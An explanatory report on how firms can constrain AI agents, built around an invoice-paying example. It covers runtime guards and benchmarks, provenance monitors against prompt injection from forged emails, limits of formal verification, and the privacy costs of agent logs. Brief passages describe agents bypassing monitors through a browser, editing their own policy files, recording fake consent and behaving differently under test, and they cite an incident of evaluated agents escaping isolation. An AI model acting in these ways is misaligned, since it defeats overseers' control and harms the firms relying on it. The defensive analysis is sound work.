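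| Guard | Runs that kept the rules (all three models) | Ordinary shop tasks completed within the rules (largest model) | Ordinary airline tasks completed within the rules (largest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.52% | 17.33% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.57% | 17.01% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% | 38.67% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% | 35.83% |

Agent-C's 100% score means that every finished run satisfied the researchers' translation of τ-bench's policies into Agent-C's language. Agent-C blocks any call that would break the translated rules, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. If the researchers had mistranslated a rule or left one out, Agent-C could still have scored 100%.

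The figure also does not measure whether the agents completed their tasks, since an agent that refused to do anything would break very few rules. With Agent-C, the Qwen3 models completed only 35–53% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the setting.

AgentSpec's 82.27% depends partly on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into its language, which they did not design. They say that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data that tools store, and report that AgentSpec failed to enforce the airline's restrictions on cancellations. AgentSpec's designers might have found a way around this limitation. Despite the failure, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C with the largest model.

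More capable models still need a guard. Without one, Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary shop tasks but in only 24% of tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden. With Agent-C as the guard, it followed the translated rules in every task and completed slightly more of the ordinary ones.

### Rules about where data came from

Suppose an agent must keep payments under a spending limit and look up the order before paying. A forged email gives a new bank account for a real supplier, and the agent looks up the order and pays €480 to that account. The payment satisfies both rules, even though the account number came from an email that anyone could have written.

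*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that can check where data came from. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action takes effect, FORGE follows these links backwards and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones.

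In the main example for FORGE, an agent reads an outside document that contains hidden instructions, reads a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the organisation. FORGE marks everything that may depend on the outside document as tainted and everything that may depend on the file as secret. It blocks the email because the email has both marks. The firm could write a similar rule to block any payment to an account number that came from an email.

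It is difficult to determine which messages influenced an agent's action. FORGE treats a language model's output as dependent on every message the model received, because it has no way to identify which ones affected it. The invoice agent reads suppliers' emails all day, so a rule against any payment that an email may have influenced would block all 400 payments a month. A more precise rule would let the amount come from an emailed invoice but require the account number to match the supplier file.

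Palumbo and colleagues compared a broad policy with a precise one on AgentDojo, using a GPT-4o agent. In all three set-ups below, the software repeated the user's original request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which helps against attacks on its own.

| Policy | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No FORGE policy | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Broad: no important action after reading untrusted material | 0.6% | 33.2% |
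| Precise: checks the origin of individual details | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The precise policy gave nearly the same protection as the broad one and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without FORGE. At that rate, the firm would have to handle about 100 of its 400 monthly invoices another way.

FORGE's rules are less convenient for the split payment because Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so whoever writes a weekly limit must track dates separately. FORGE can also use a language model to translate ordinary sentences into rules, but the model may leave out a condition or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking, before anyone uses the rules, that they cover every requirement in the original text and that each one has a basis in it.

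### When blocking an action helps the agent succeed

Blocking does not always make an agent less useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four simple checks on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Their agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The airline's booking software carries out any correctly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failed runs, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

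Each check reads the proposed request and the current database, and either allows the request or rejects it with a reason. For example, one check rejects cancellations that the airline's rules don't allow. With the four checks in place, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat of the experiment with three times as many runs, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

The checks helped because a forbidden cancellation also meant failing the task. The agent learned from a rejection that something was wrong while it could still choose another action. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the explanation rather than the block itself.

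The cancellation check produced almost all of the improvement, and all 161 of its rejections were correct. Only 2 of the baggage check's 42 rejections were correct. Blocking a bad request did not guarantee that the agent would complete the task. On one task, the agent repeatedly received the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

In the benchmark's shop, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, similar checks did not help. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance, although a mistake in one check did block some corrected requests that the shop's software would have accepted. The researchers wrote and tested the airline checks on the same 50 tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran that test only once, and the checks worsened its results on three tasks.

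An invoice agent might make a similar silent mistake by paying the same invoice twice. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested for this kind of error in simulated purchasing projects. The user asked for steps one at a time, sometimes out of order, and sometimes mentioned a finished step again without wanting it repeated. An agent passed only if it handled the whole project correctly.

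Given only the conversation, the Qwen3-235B model passed 38% of projects. An accurate checklist of finished steps raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn, such as "already done", raised it to 84%. The pass rate reached 98% when a program also blocked steps that the agent should not take. These differences were smaller when the model reasoned before each turn. In one example, the agent repeated a step that the checklist marked as done, so showing the invoice agent that an invoice is "paid" may not stop it from paying again.

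Blocking made results worse on another benchmark, where the agent had to judge from ordinary text whether a task was due. A smaller model did worse when a program enforced these judgements than when it had only the conversation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement is worthwhile when errors are frequent and a program can recognise them from stored data. For example, a program can recognise a duplicate invoice number this way, but not a suspicious tone in a supplier's email.

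### What a monitor cannot enforce

Even a perfect check cannot enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's actions one by one and can halt it before the next action. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules requiring that "nothing bad happens".

A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair the violation. "No payment above €500 without approval" is a safety property. If the agent tries to pay €900 without approval, the monitor can halt it just before the money leaves.

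"Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. The agent has not broken the rule as long as it could still pay, so halting it never prevents a violation and instead guarantees that the invoice stays unpaid.

A deadline helps only partly. "Every valid invoice gets paid within 30 days" is a safety property, because an unpaid invoice breaks the rule at a definite time. But the monitor still cannot enforce it, because halting the agent does not keep the deadline from passing. The firm needs a program that can act itself, for example by paying the invoice or alerting the clerk on day 25.

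Newer monitors that refuse a single action and let the agent continue also cannot force an action, as Zhang and colleagues note. Agent-C's language can express rules such as "after receiving a valid invoice, pay it", and Agent-C lets the agent continue as long as a payment could still follow. If the model stops before paying, Agent-C can only end the run with an error, and its formal guarantee covers only runs that end without an error.

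Other rules are difficult because they compare several possible runs. Michael Clarkson and Schneider call them hyperproperties. Suppose the firm does not want its suppliers to find out when it is short of cash, so it requires that the timing of payments not depend on its bank balance. With €200,000 in the bank, the agent pays an invoice on Monday. With €2,000 and everything else the same, it would have waited until Thursday. Either date is acceptable by itself, but the agent breaks the rule because the dates differ. A monitor cannot compare the two runs because only one of them happens.

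"Text in an email must not change which account gets paid" is a rule of the same kind. FORGE replaces it with a stricter rule that needs only one run. The stricter rule blocks the payment if the email may have influenced the account number, even if the agent would have chosen the same account without the email. The firm could instead run the agent twice with payments switched off, once with the email and once without. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a difference between the two runs would not prove that the email caused it.

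### What every monitor depends on

Even a well-written, enforceable rule protects the firm only if the monitor receives every relevant action, the agent cannot alter the monitor, and the monitor's information is accurate.

Some of an agent's actions may bypass the monitor. FORGE intercepts tool calls and requests made through common web software, but not data that a program sends over a direct network connection. If the invoice agent can also use a browser in which the clerk has logged in to the bank, a limit on its payment tool does not restrict payments made through the browser. Setting the limit at the bank is safer because the bank must process every payment.

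The agent must also be unable to change the rules or switch off the monitor. The guarantee from Palumbo and colleagues does not cover any policy that would let an agent do either. For example, an invoice agent that can edit files should not have access to the file containing its policy. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under evaluation is evidence that isolation can fail even at a leading developer.

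The monitor's behavior when it fails also matters. In the experiments by Reddy and colleagues, the software allowed a request whenever a check crashed, so that programming errors would not block legitimate work. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but for payments it would be safer to refuse the request, because an attacker might find an invoice that crashes the check.

Even an intact monitor can make the wrong decision if its information is false. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must stay within a budget and pays through instructions that each have a maximum amount. The monitor keeps a ledger of these maximums. The agent stays within its budget only if the ledger lists every instruction that the payment provider has issued and the provider never charges more than the maximum, including fees and repeated attempts. If the ledger shows €450 and the provider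 adds a fee of €9, the firm spends €459, even if there is a mathematical proof that the ledger stays within budget.

Approvals can also be false. For rules that required the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool to record it. If an agent had recorded consent without asking the customer, the run would presumably still have counted as following the rules. The firm's clerk should therefore approve payments directly in the monitor, using a login the agent does not have.

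Correct information can also become outdated between the check and the payment. Agent-C assumes that no other program changes the stored data while it works. Suppose two agents each prepare a payment of €450 against the same order at once. The recorded total is zero at both checks, so the firm pays €900 without approval. To prevent this, the payment system must reserve the amount as part of the check, so that the second agent's check includes the first €450.

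## Judging what a formal proof covers

A monitor is a program, and it may contain mistakes that no test triggers. Formal verification can rule out a stated kind of mistake in every possible run. But a proof relates a model of the system, a model of its surroundings, and a specification, and any of these descriptions may be inaccurate.

Suppose the firm's payment program has only one instruction that sends money:

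```
if the supplier is on the approved list:
    pay the account on file for that supplier
```

The specification requires every payment to go to the account on file for an approved supplier. The model of the system is the program's text, read according to the rules of the programming language. The model of the surroundings assumes that the database returns its latest entry and that the bank pays the account it is given. Money leaves only through the program's second line, which runs only if the supplier is on the list, and the account number comes from the file. The proof therefore shows, as no number of correct payments could, that the program meets the specification for every invoice, even if a forged email has completely deceived the agent.

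Suppose a thief poses as a real supplier and writes to the firm asking it to update the supplier's bank details, and a clerk does so. The next day, the program finds the supplier on the list, looks up the account and pays €480 to the thief. The proof is still valid, because the money went to the account on file.

The firm could adopt a stricter specification that requires every payment to go to an account the supplier owns. The program's text alone is not enough to prove this, because the program can check only the database, which may be wrong about who owns an account. The proof must also assume that every account on file belongs to the right supplier. Somebody still has to make sure that this is true, for example by telephoning the supplier on a known number before changing an entry. Trying to prove the stricter rule at least identifies which fact the firm must check.

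Other failures can also leave a proof intact:

| What goes wrong | Inaccurate part | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is running an older version of the program than the one in the proof | Model of the system | Compare the running file's hash with that of the verified file |
| The bank repeats a payment after a lost connection | Model of the surroundings | Have the bank reject repeated payment numbers |
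| The program pays the same invoice twice | Specification, which does not mention duplicates | Require at most one payment per invoice number |

### Why no program can check every other program

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do. Paying an unapproved supplier at some point is a non-trivial behavioural property. A text search can decide whether a program contains the word "pay", because that is a property of the program's text.

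The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that decides whether any program ever pays an unapproved supplier. Take any program *A* and input *i*, and write a new program *T* that does two things:

1. It runs *A* on *i*, with payments switched off.
2. It then pays an unapproved supplier.

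*T* reaches the second step only if *A* stops on *i*, so the checker's verdict on *T* would reveal whether *A* stops. No procedure can determine this for every *A* and *i*, so the checker cannot exist. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial property, with different behaviour in the second step.

The theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs. It does not prevent anyone from verifying a particular program, such as the two-line payment program. Programmers can also write in a restricted language that makes checking possible, or supply a proof along with the program. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe, so that it never approves an unsafe program but does reject some safe ones.

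A firm can control an agent's payments by sending every request through the payment program, whose property holds whatever the agent does. The firm then does not have to predict whether the agent will ever request a payment to an unapproved supplier.

### Whether an agent could gain a permission it lacks

The firm might also want proof that its agent can never gain the right to edit bank details. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this kind of question in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model uses a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that resource. Commands change the table when certain rights are present. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user the right to edit it. Commands can also create new users and resources.

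They proved that no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether some sequence of commands would give a particular user a particular right. A table that can grow without limit can imitate any computer, using its rows as memory and the rights as symbols. One can arrange the commands so that the user gets the right exactly when the imitated program stops, so deciding whether the user can get it would again mean deciding whether an arbitrary program stops.

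A small firm's permissions can be much easier to analyse. Suppose there are five users and programs in total, ten resources and three kinds of right, that nobody can add to any of these sets, and that commands only ever grant rights. The table has 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 possible entries. A checker can apply every permitted command until no new entries appear, which takes at most 150 additions, and then see whether the agent has the right to edit bank details. If commands can also remove rights, there are up to 2¹⁵⁰ possible tables, which is an enormous but finite number.

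Harrison and colleagues also proved that the question is decidable in some restricted cases. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

One of the restricted cases also shows that a published proof can be wrong. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. One was in a proof about systems in which each command makes a single change. The proof wrongly treated these systems as if rights only accumulated.

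An agent that can create helper agents and give them rights is closer to the hard general case. The firm can make the analysis easier by limiting the number of helpers. It can also limit each helper to rights its creator already has. Under that second limit, if the agent starts without the right to edit bank details and nobody else grants it, no chain of helpers can acquire it.

A formal proof about who can obtain an access right doesn't cover how they use it. For example, a clerk who is authorized to edit a file could still enter a thief's account number in it.

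### How large a network a verifier can handle

The payment program and the permission table do not include the language model. To prove something about the model's judgement, a verifier has to analyse a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose numerical settings come from training. Many networks use a step called a ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU therefore has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

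The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that early methods could end up considering every combination of ReLU cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) put off splitting each ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible, which made many splits unnecessary. This let them handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

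Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. If a property is false, it is easy to check that a given input violates it, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such an input in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

A benchmark in the annual competition for neural-network verifiers shows where the difficulty comes from. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks for values of 0 (false) or 1 (true) that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". One way to express this condition is with the ReLU

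max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)),

which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. The network must also exclude values between 0 and 1. The expression max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1) does this, because between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it does not determine how long a particular network will take to verify. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on four other benchmarks. A tool settles a question by proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

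| Network | Parameters | Property | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice given to pilots | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The same label throughout a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The right label after small changes to an image's pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The right label after changing each pixel by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

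Tools for verifying small neural networks have improved. The original ACAS Xu questions took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, and eleven took part a year later.

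A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner settled every question about it. Some of those questions involved changing only one pixel, while the transformer benchmark excludes the easiest cases. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain operations that are harder to analyse than ReLUs.

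Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every case with a known violation, so the benchmark might not expose a tool that wrongly approved everything. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty. Most penalties went to one tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

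Verifiers also tend to model networks using exact numbers, while computers round them. If an input lies very close to the boundary between two decisions, the running network's decision may differ from that of the network in the proof.

### What a proof about a small network leaves out

Of these networks, the competition's sentence classifiers are the closest to the invoice agent's work. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs then labels the list.

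The designers generated rewordings of a sentence and converted each into a point described by 30 numbers. The property holds if the network gives the right label everywhere in the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all these points. The two best tools proved the property for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662.

The firm could build a filter for forged emails in the same way, but it would learn little about forgeries from a proof about a box, because a new wording might produce numbers outside the box, and a violation inside the box might not correspond to any real sentence. The proof also would not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

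A stable answer can also be wrong. The two vision transformers in the competition labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A proof that small changes to one image leave the network's answer unchanged does not show that the network will recognise other images.

The language model that runs an agent is far larger than VGG16. Qwen3-235B, one of the models researchers tested on simulated purchasing projects, has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many. The firm would also want a property that holds for every email, not only for small variations on one.

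A model with fixed parameters and limits on the length of its input and output can receive only finitely many inputs, so a procedure could in principle verify it by trying them all. The halting problem therefore doesn't make verifying such a model impossible, though people often cite it as a reason that nobody could. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. Language models divide text into pieces called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ messages of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read the answers may have to try every input. A verifier that analyses the model's internal calculations might avoid this, but so far such methods struggle even with tiny transformers.

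The same paper recommends restricting the inputs to a structured set. Suppose that instead of an email, the agent receives a form that names one of 40 suppliers and an amount between €0.01 and €500. There are only two million possible forms, so the firm could try them all. The result would hold only if the instructions and memory stayed the same and the model always gave the same answer to the same form. An agent restricted to such forms would also be doing work that ordinary software can do.

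Another approach is to train a model so that a small change to its input can cause only a small change in its output, a constraint called a Lipschitz bound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this reduces accuracy and provides only very weak guarantees. The approach also seems a poor fit for invoices, since changing one digit of an account number should completely change the agent's decision.

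### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that a system come with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability.

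Some researchers argue that tests are not enough when an adversary may find a dangerous input that the testers missed. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

For the firm, a guarantee of this kind might start from an estimate that at most 1 payment in 1,000 relies on a false bank record. If the payment program provably pays only accounts on file, false records should cause at most 0.4 misdirected payments a month on average, or a loss of €2,400 a year. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the expected loss could be €24,000 a year, even though the proof is correct. The estimate has to come from checking records, and it becomes outdated if thieves change their methods.

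Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious risks. Companies have invested heavily in the safety of self-driving cars, but none can prove that its cars will not crash. Engineers formally verified the design of the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. The verification ruled out certain design errors but could not guarantee a successful landing or even rule out a defective transistor.

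One proposed use of formal proof is to guarantee that a machine for making DNA will not produce anything harmful. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Simulating a human body would also require detailed data about its starting state, which nobody knows how to collect.

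Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and that where the model is uncertain, it can overestimate the danger. For example, the firm could treat every account number that changed in the last 30 days as false, without a theory of how thieves write emails. Similarly, a DNA machine could refuse every sequence not on a list of known harmless ones.

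This is a strong reply, but overestimating danger makes a system less useful. The firm would hold up payments to every supplier that had really changed banks, and the machine would refuse most new research. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a model can be cautious enough to be safe and still allow the work people want done.

Supporters also point out that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they do not need a method that works for every existing system. This answers the objection from Rice's theorem and works well for a program's own behaviour. For instance, a programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its assigned memory.

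It is much harder to prove that a program will not harm something else. An agent might send an ordinary request to a supplier's server and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. A proof that rules this out would need a model of that server, including its unknown bugs, and of every other system the agent might contact. The firm could restrict the agent to the bank's server, but many agents are useful because they can contact other servers.

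Critics also ask how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The firm can compare its own payment program with the verified version, but it cannot inspect a model it rents over the internet. A cryptographic proof might show which program ran without revealing its data, but it would not make the world model more accurate.

The two sides agree on more than their strongest statements suggest. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Max Tegmark argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are. That comparison supports a weaker demand than proof, because regulators approve medicines mainly on trial results.

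Both sides accept that proofs can make software and hardware more reliable, but they disagree about whether proofs can guarantee against serious harm in the physical world. For the invoice agent, the critics are right that a proof cannot establish who owns a bank account. The firm can still measure how often its records are wrong and use the proof to work out how much that error rate could cost, but nobody has a comparable error rate for the harms of a new virus.

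### When an AI system writes the proof

Formal proofs take skilled people a long time to write, so firms have mostly reserved them for systems where mistakes are very expensive. AI systems could make them much cheaper. A firm would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a separate, much simpler program can check every step. An untrusted system could submit a payment program with a proof, and the firm would use the program only if the proof passed.

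The 2026 competition offers some evidence that AI can help build verification tools. A small team built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 2,279 points against the winner's 2,344 in the main track, and received no penalties for wrong answers. However, nobody has proved that Vibecheck, which checks networks, is itself correct. A small checker for its results would give stronger assurance than its competition record.

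In the same talk, Tegmark also describes an automated procedure that studied a network trained to add numbers and produced a Python program that does the same task. His group then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the program correctly adds any numbers, not only those in the training data. He calls this a toy example.

The result covers only the Python program, so a firm that kept using the original network would also need a proof that the network and the program always agree. The approach could work for the part of the invoice agent that compares an invoice with its order, because a short program can do that. It is less clear whether any short program could recognise a forged email.

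As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes relatively more important, because a proof checker cannot verify that it expresses what the firm wanted. Suppose the firm's rule is "pay only approved suppliers". The firm orders from an approved supplier on Monday and removes that supplier from the approved list on Wednesday, before the invoice falls due on Thursday. A specification that requires approval at the time of the order allows the payment, while one that requires approval at the time of payment forbids it. An AI system could prove that a program satisfies either one.

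Rules that a language model writes may also miss hazards, as o1's did in the AgentSpec experiments, and a valid proof that a monitor enforces those rules would not cover the missed hazards. Comparing the rules with the original text can reveal omissions, but that text may be ambiguous, as in the case of the removed supplier.

An operator can look for such ambiguities by asking for concrete cases where two translations give different answers. Even if the firm's owner can't read a logical formula, they can decide whether to pay the removed supplier on Thursday.

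The firm can also test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. If the proof still succeeds after the check against the approved list is deleted, the specification is too weak. The specification must also require the program to pay valid invoices, because a program that never pays anyone satisfies "pay only approved suppliers".

### What a firm can prove about an agent today

Proofs are most practical for the small, precisely defined components around the language model:

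| Component | Example of a property that a firm could prove | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | No payment above €500 leaves without a recorded approval | Every payment passes through the monitor |
| Permissions | The agent cannot gain the right to edit bank details | The model includes every command that changes permissions |
| Payment protocol | Two agents cannot spend the same budget | The agents and the bank follow the protocol |

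The proof for the monitor can cover only the kinds of rules that a monitor can enforce at runtime. The proof's main assumption is false if the agent can reach the bank through a browser.

The payment protocol suits model checking, in which a program examines every state a system can reach. In the earlier case of two agents that each check a recorded total and then pay €450, the four steps can occur in six orders. In four of these, both agents check before either has paid, so both payments go through. A few tests might use only the two safe orders, but a model checker would find the others. It could also confirm that reserving the money as part of the check removes the problem.

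Ten agents with two steps each can act in about 2.4 quadrillion orders, but a model checker does not have to try each one. If each agent has either not started, passed its check, paid or been refused, there are at most 4¹⁰ combinations of states, or about a million, which an ordinary computer can examine. The method becomes impractical if the model also includes everything a language model might write, so engineers usually let the agent in the model request anything at any time and prove that the protocol still stays safe.

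Michael and Roesner's survey of permission systems found that even these proofs are uncommon. A buyer can ask the vendor exactly which property it proved, under what assumptions, and for which version of the software. Without those details, "formally verified" might refer to a single component or an old version.

A proof about the model's own judgement would require much more than a faster verifier. The firm wants its agent to reject forged invoices, but a forgery can match a genuine invoice word for word and differ only in who sent it, so no specification based on the text alone can separate the two. By planting forgeries, the firm can still measure how often the kinds of fraud it has thought of deceive the agent. Where the firm can state a requirement precisely, as with the approved list, it should move the decision from the language model into ordinary code that it can verify.

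## Deciding how much of an agent's activity to record

Reputation scores, running totals and measured error rates all come from records of what an agent did. A firm that keeps no records can't tell a reliable invoice agent from a lucky one, or find out how a thief got paid. But the records also describe people who never agreed to have information about them used to assess an AI agent, such as the firm's suppliers and the clerk who approves payments.

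*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, as well as its reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

Recording an agent's reasoning can reveal errors that its results don't show. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that assess a heart patient and both reach the correct score of 2. One skipped a rule about age and inferred high blood pressure from a kidney test instead of reading the patient's notes, so it could easily get the next patient wrong. However, as the paper acknowledges, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A log of reasoning can therefore expose people's private details without showing the true cause of a mistake.

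### What an invoice log reveals

The full log of one €480 payment might contain the supplier's email, the invoice, the account number, the agent's reasoning and the clerk's approval. If the supplier is self-employed, the log includes a person's name, home address and bank account. An invoice from a clinic may name the employee it treated. The approvals show how quickly the clerk works and which planted forgeries the clerk missed. The logs of many payments show what the firm buys, what prices it has negotiated and when it starts paying late.

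| Reader | What the reader needs to know | What the full log would also reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the firm's manager) | Why a payment went wrong | The clerk's speed and mistakes |
| Relying party (the firm's bank) | Whether large payments had approval | The firm's suppliers and prices |
| Auditor | Whether payments match orders | Private emails and home addresses |
| The public | Whether the agent is reliable | All of this, with no way to take it back |

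Keeping a full record of an agent's activity does not make the agent accountable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a detailed tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. Such a history may also give developers and auditors access to workers' actions and private records that they don't need. The paper recommends limiting who can read a log, for what purpose and for how long, and providing a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires.

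A complete log is also a target for theft because it can contain passwords and access keys. *Soei* (2026), which examined five months of one developer's work with programming agents, found strings that looked like such secrets in 16 of 45 sessions. The agents had written 97% of the affected records, because they repeated secrets in their messages and commands. Soei's own log contained none, because the software filters each record before saving it. Such a filter can still miss a secret in an unfamiliar format.

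### What one lasting identifier joins together

Suppose the invoice agent uses the identifier "agent-7" with all 40 suppliers, and they rate it in a public registry. Each supplier knows only about its own invoices, but anyone who collects the ratings can list the firm's suppliers and see that several complained about late payment in March. If agent-7 also books the owner's travel, the identifier links the firm's purchases to the owner's movements.

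Replacing names with pseudonyms may not hide who people are, because patterns of behaviour can identify them. *KTP-Problems* (Perkins, 2025), a draft list of open problems in the proposed Kinetic Trust Protocol, cites research in which four location points identified 95% of individuals. Perkins believes that records of agents' actions are less revealing than locations, but admits that this is unproven. The only operator of a rare kind of agent would be especially easy to identify.

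The firm could instead give its agent a different identifier for each supplier, so that nobody could link the records. But then a dishonest operator could escape a bad record without penalty by switching identifiers (whitewashing), or use its 40 identifiers to pose as 40 separate agents (a Sybil attack).

Identifiers that each person can obtain only once per market avoid the worst of both problems. Another compromise is to let participants change pseudonyms but carry their scores with them. *Reputation Systems for Supply Chains* (2023) lists a group of systems based on such temporary pseudonyms. To prevent whitewashing, bad scores must carry over as well as good ones. But the score can link a participant's old and new pseudonyms. If an agent with a score of 723 disappears and another with 723 appears a minute later, they are probably the same agent. Rounding scores into broad bands makes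 pseudonyms harder to link but scores less informative.

A central service can also link an agent's records while hiding those links from everyone else. *Sandi* (2024) describes a centralised reputation system designed to protect scores from tampering, keep reports private and prevent others from linking a participant's activities. Reports can only lower a score, which then recovers at a fixed rate. A malicious report therefore does no permanent damage, but a dishonest agent may also benefit by waiting for its score to recover.

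Privacy can make ratings more accurate, because a supplier that depends on a firm's business might not dare to criticise the firm's agent openly. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) proposes holding feedback in escrow and publishing only a random sample, so that neither side can easily trace a rating to a person. However, anonymous raters are harder to check for Sybils.

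### Recording less, or keeping it for less time

The simplest protection is to delete the log early. But if the firm deletes entries after 30 days and a real supplier takes 60 days to ask what happened to its €480, the evidence will be gone. The firm would also have only about 400 payments on record. If all of them were correct, they would support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 134, compared with 1 in 800 for a six-month record.

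The firm could delete the entries and keep only a tally, such as "2,400 payments, no known errors". However, if the firm later changed the model, the tally would not show which payments had tested the old model's judgement. If the firm discovered a fraud, it could not search past entries for similar ones.

Another option is to record metadata (facts about an action, such as its time and type) without the content. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that always records usage figures, such as the length of each tool call, but records prompts and tool arguments only if the user opts in. The platform asks each user to choose, with no option preselected, and attaches the choice to every record so that content isn't let through by mistake after the user changes it. This protects the agent's user, but a supplier whose email ends up in the prompt has no say in whether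 it is recorded.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what can be learned from different kinds of log. They simulated data-processing tasks for several customers and planted faults in them. One fault caused a task to produce 16 records belonging to customer B instead of 64 belonging to customer A. They exported a log of each run in 15 forms. A diagnostic program read each log and proposed a repair if it found enough evidence, and another program then reran the task. Separately, a simulated attacker with a list of 32 possible customers tried to identify the right one from the same log.

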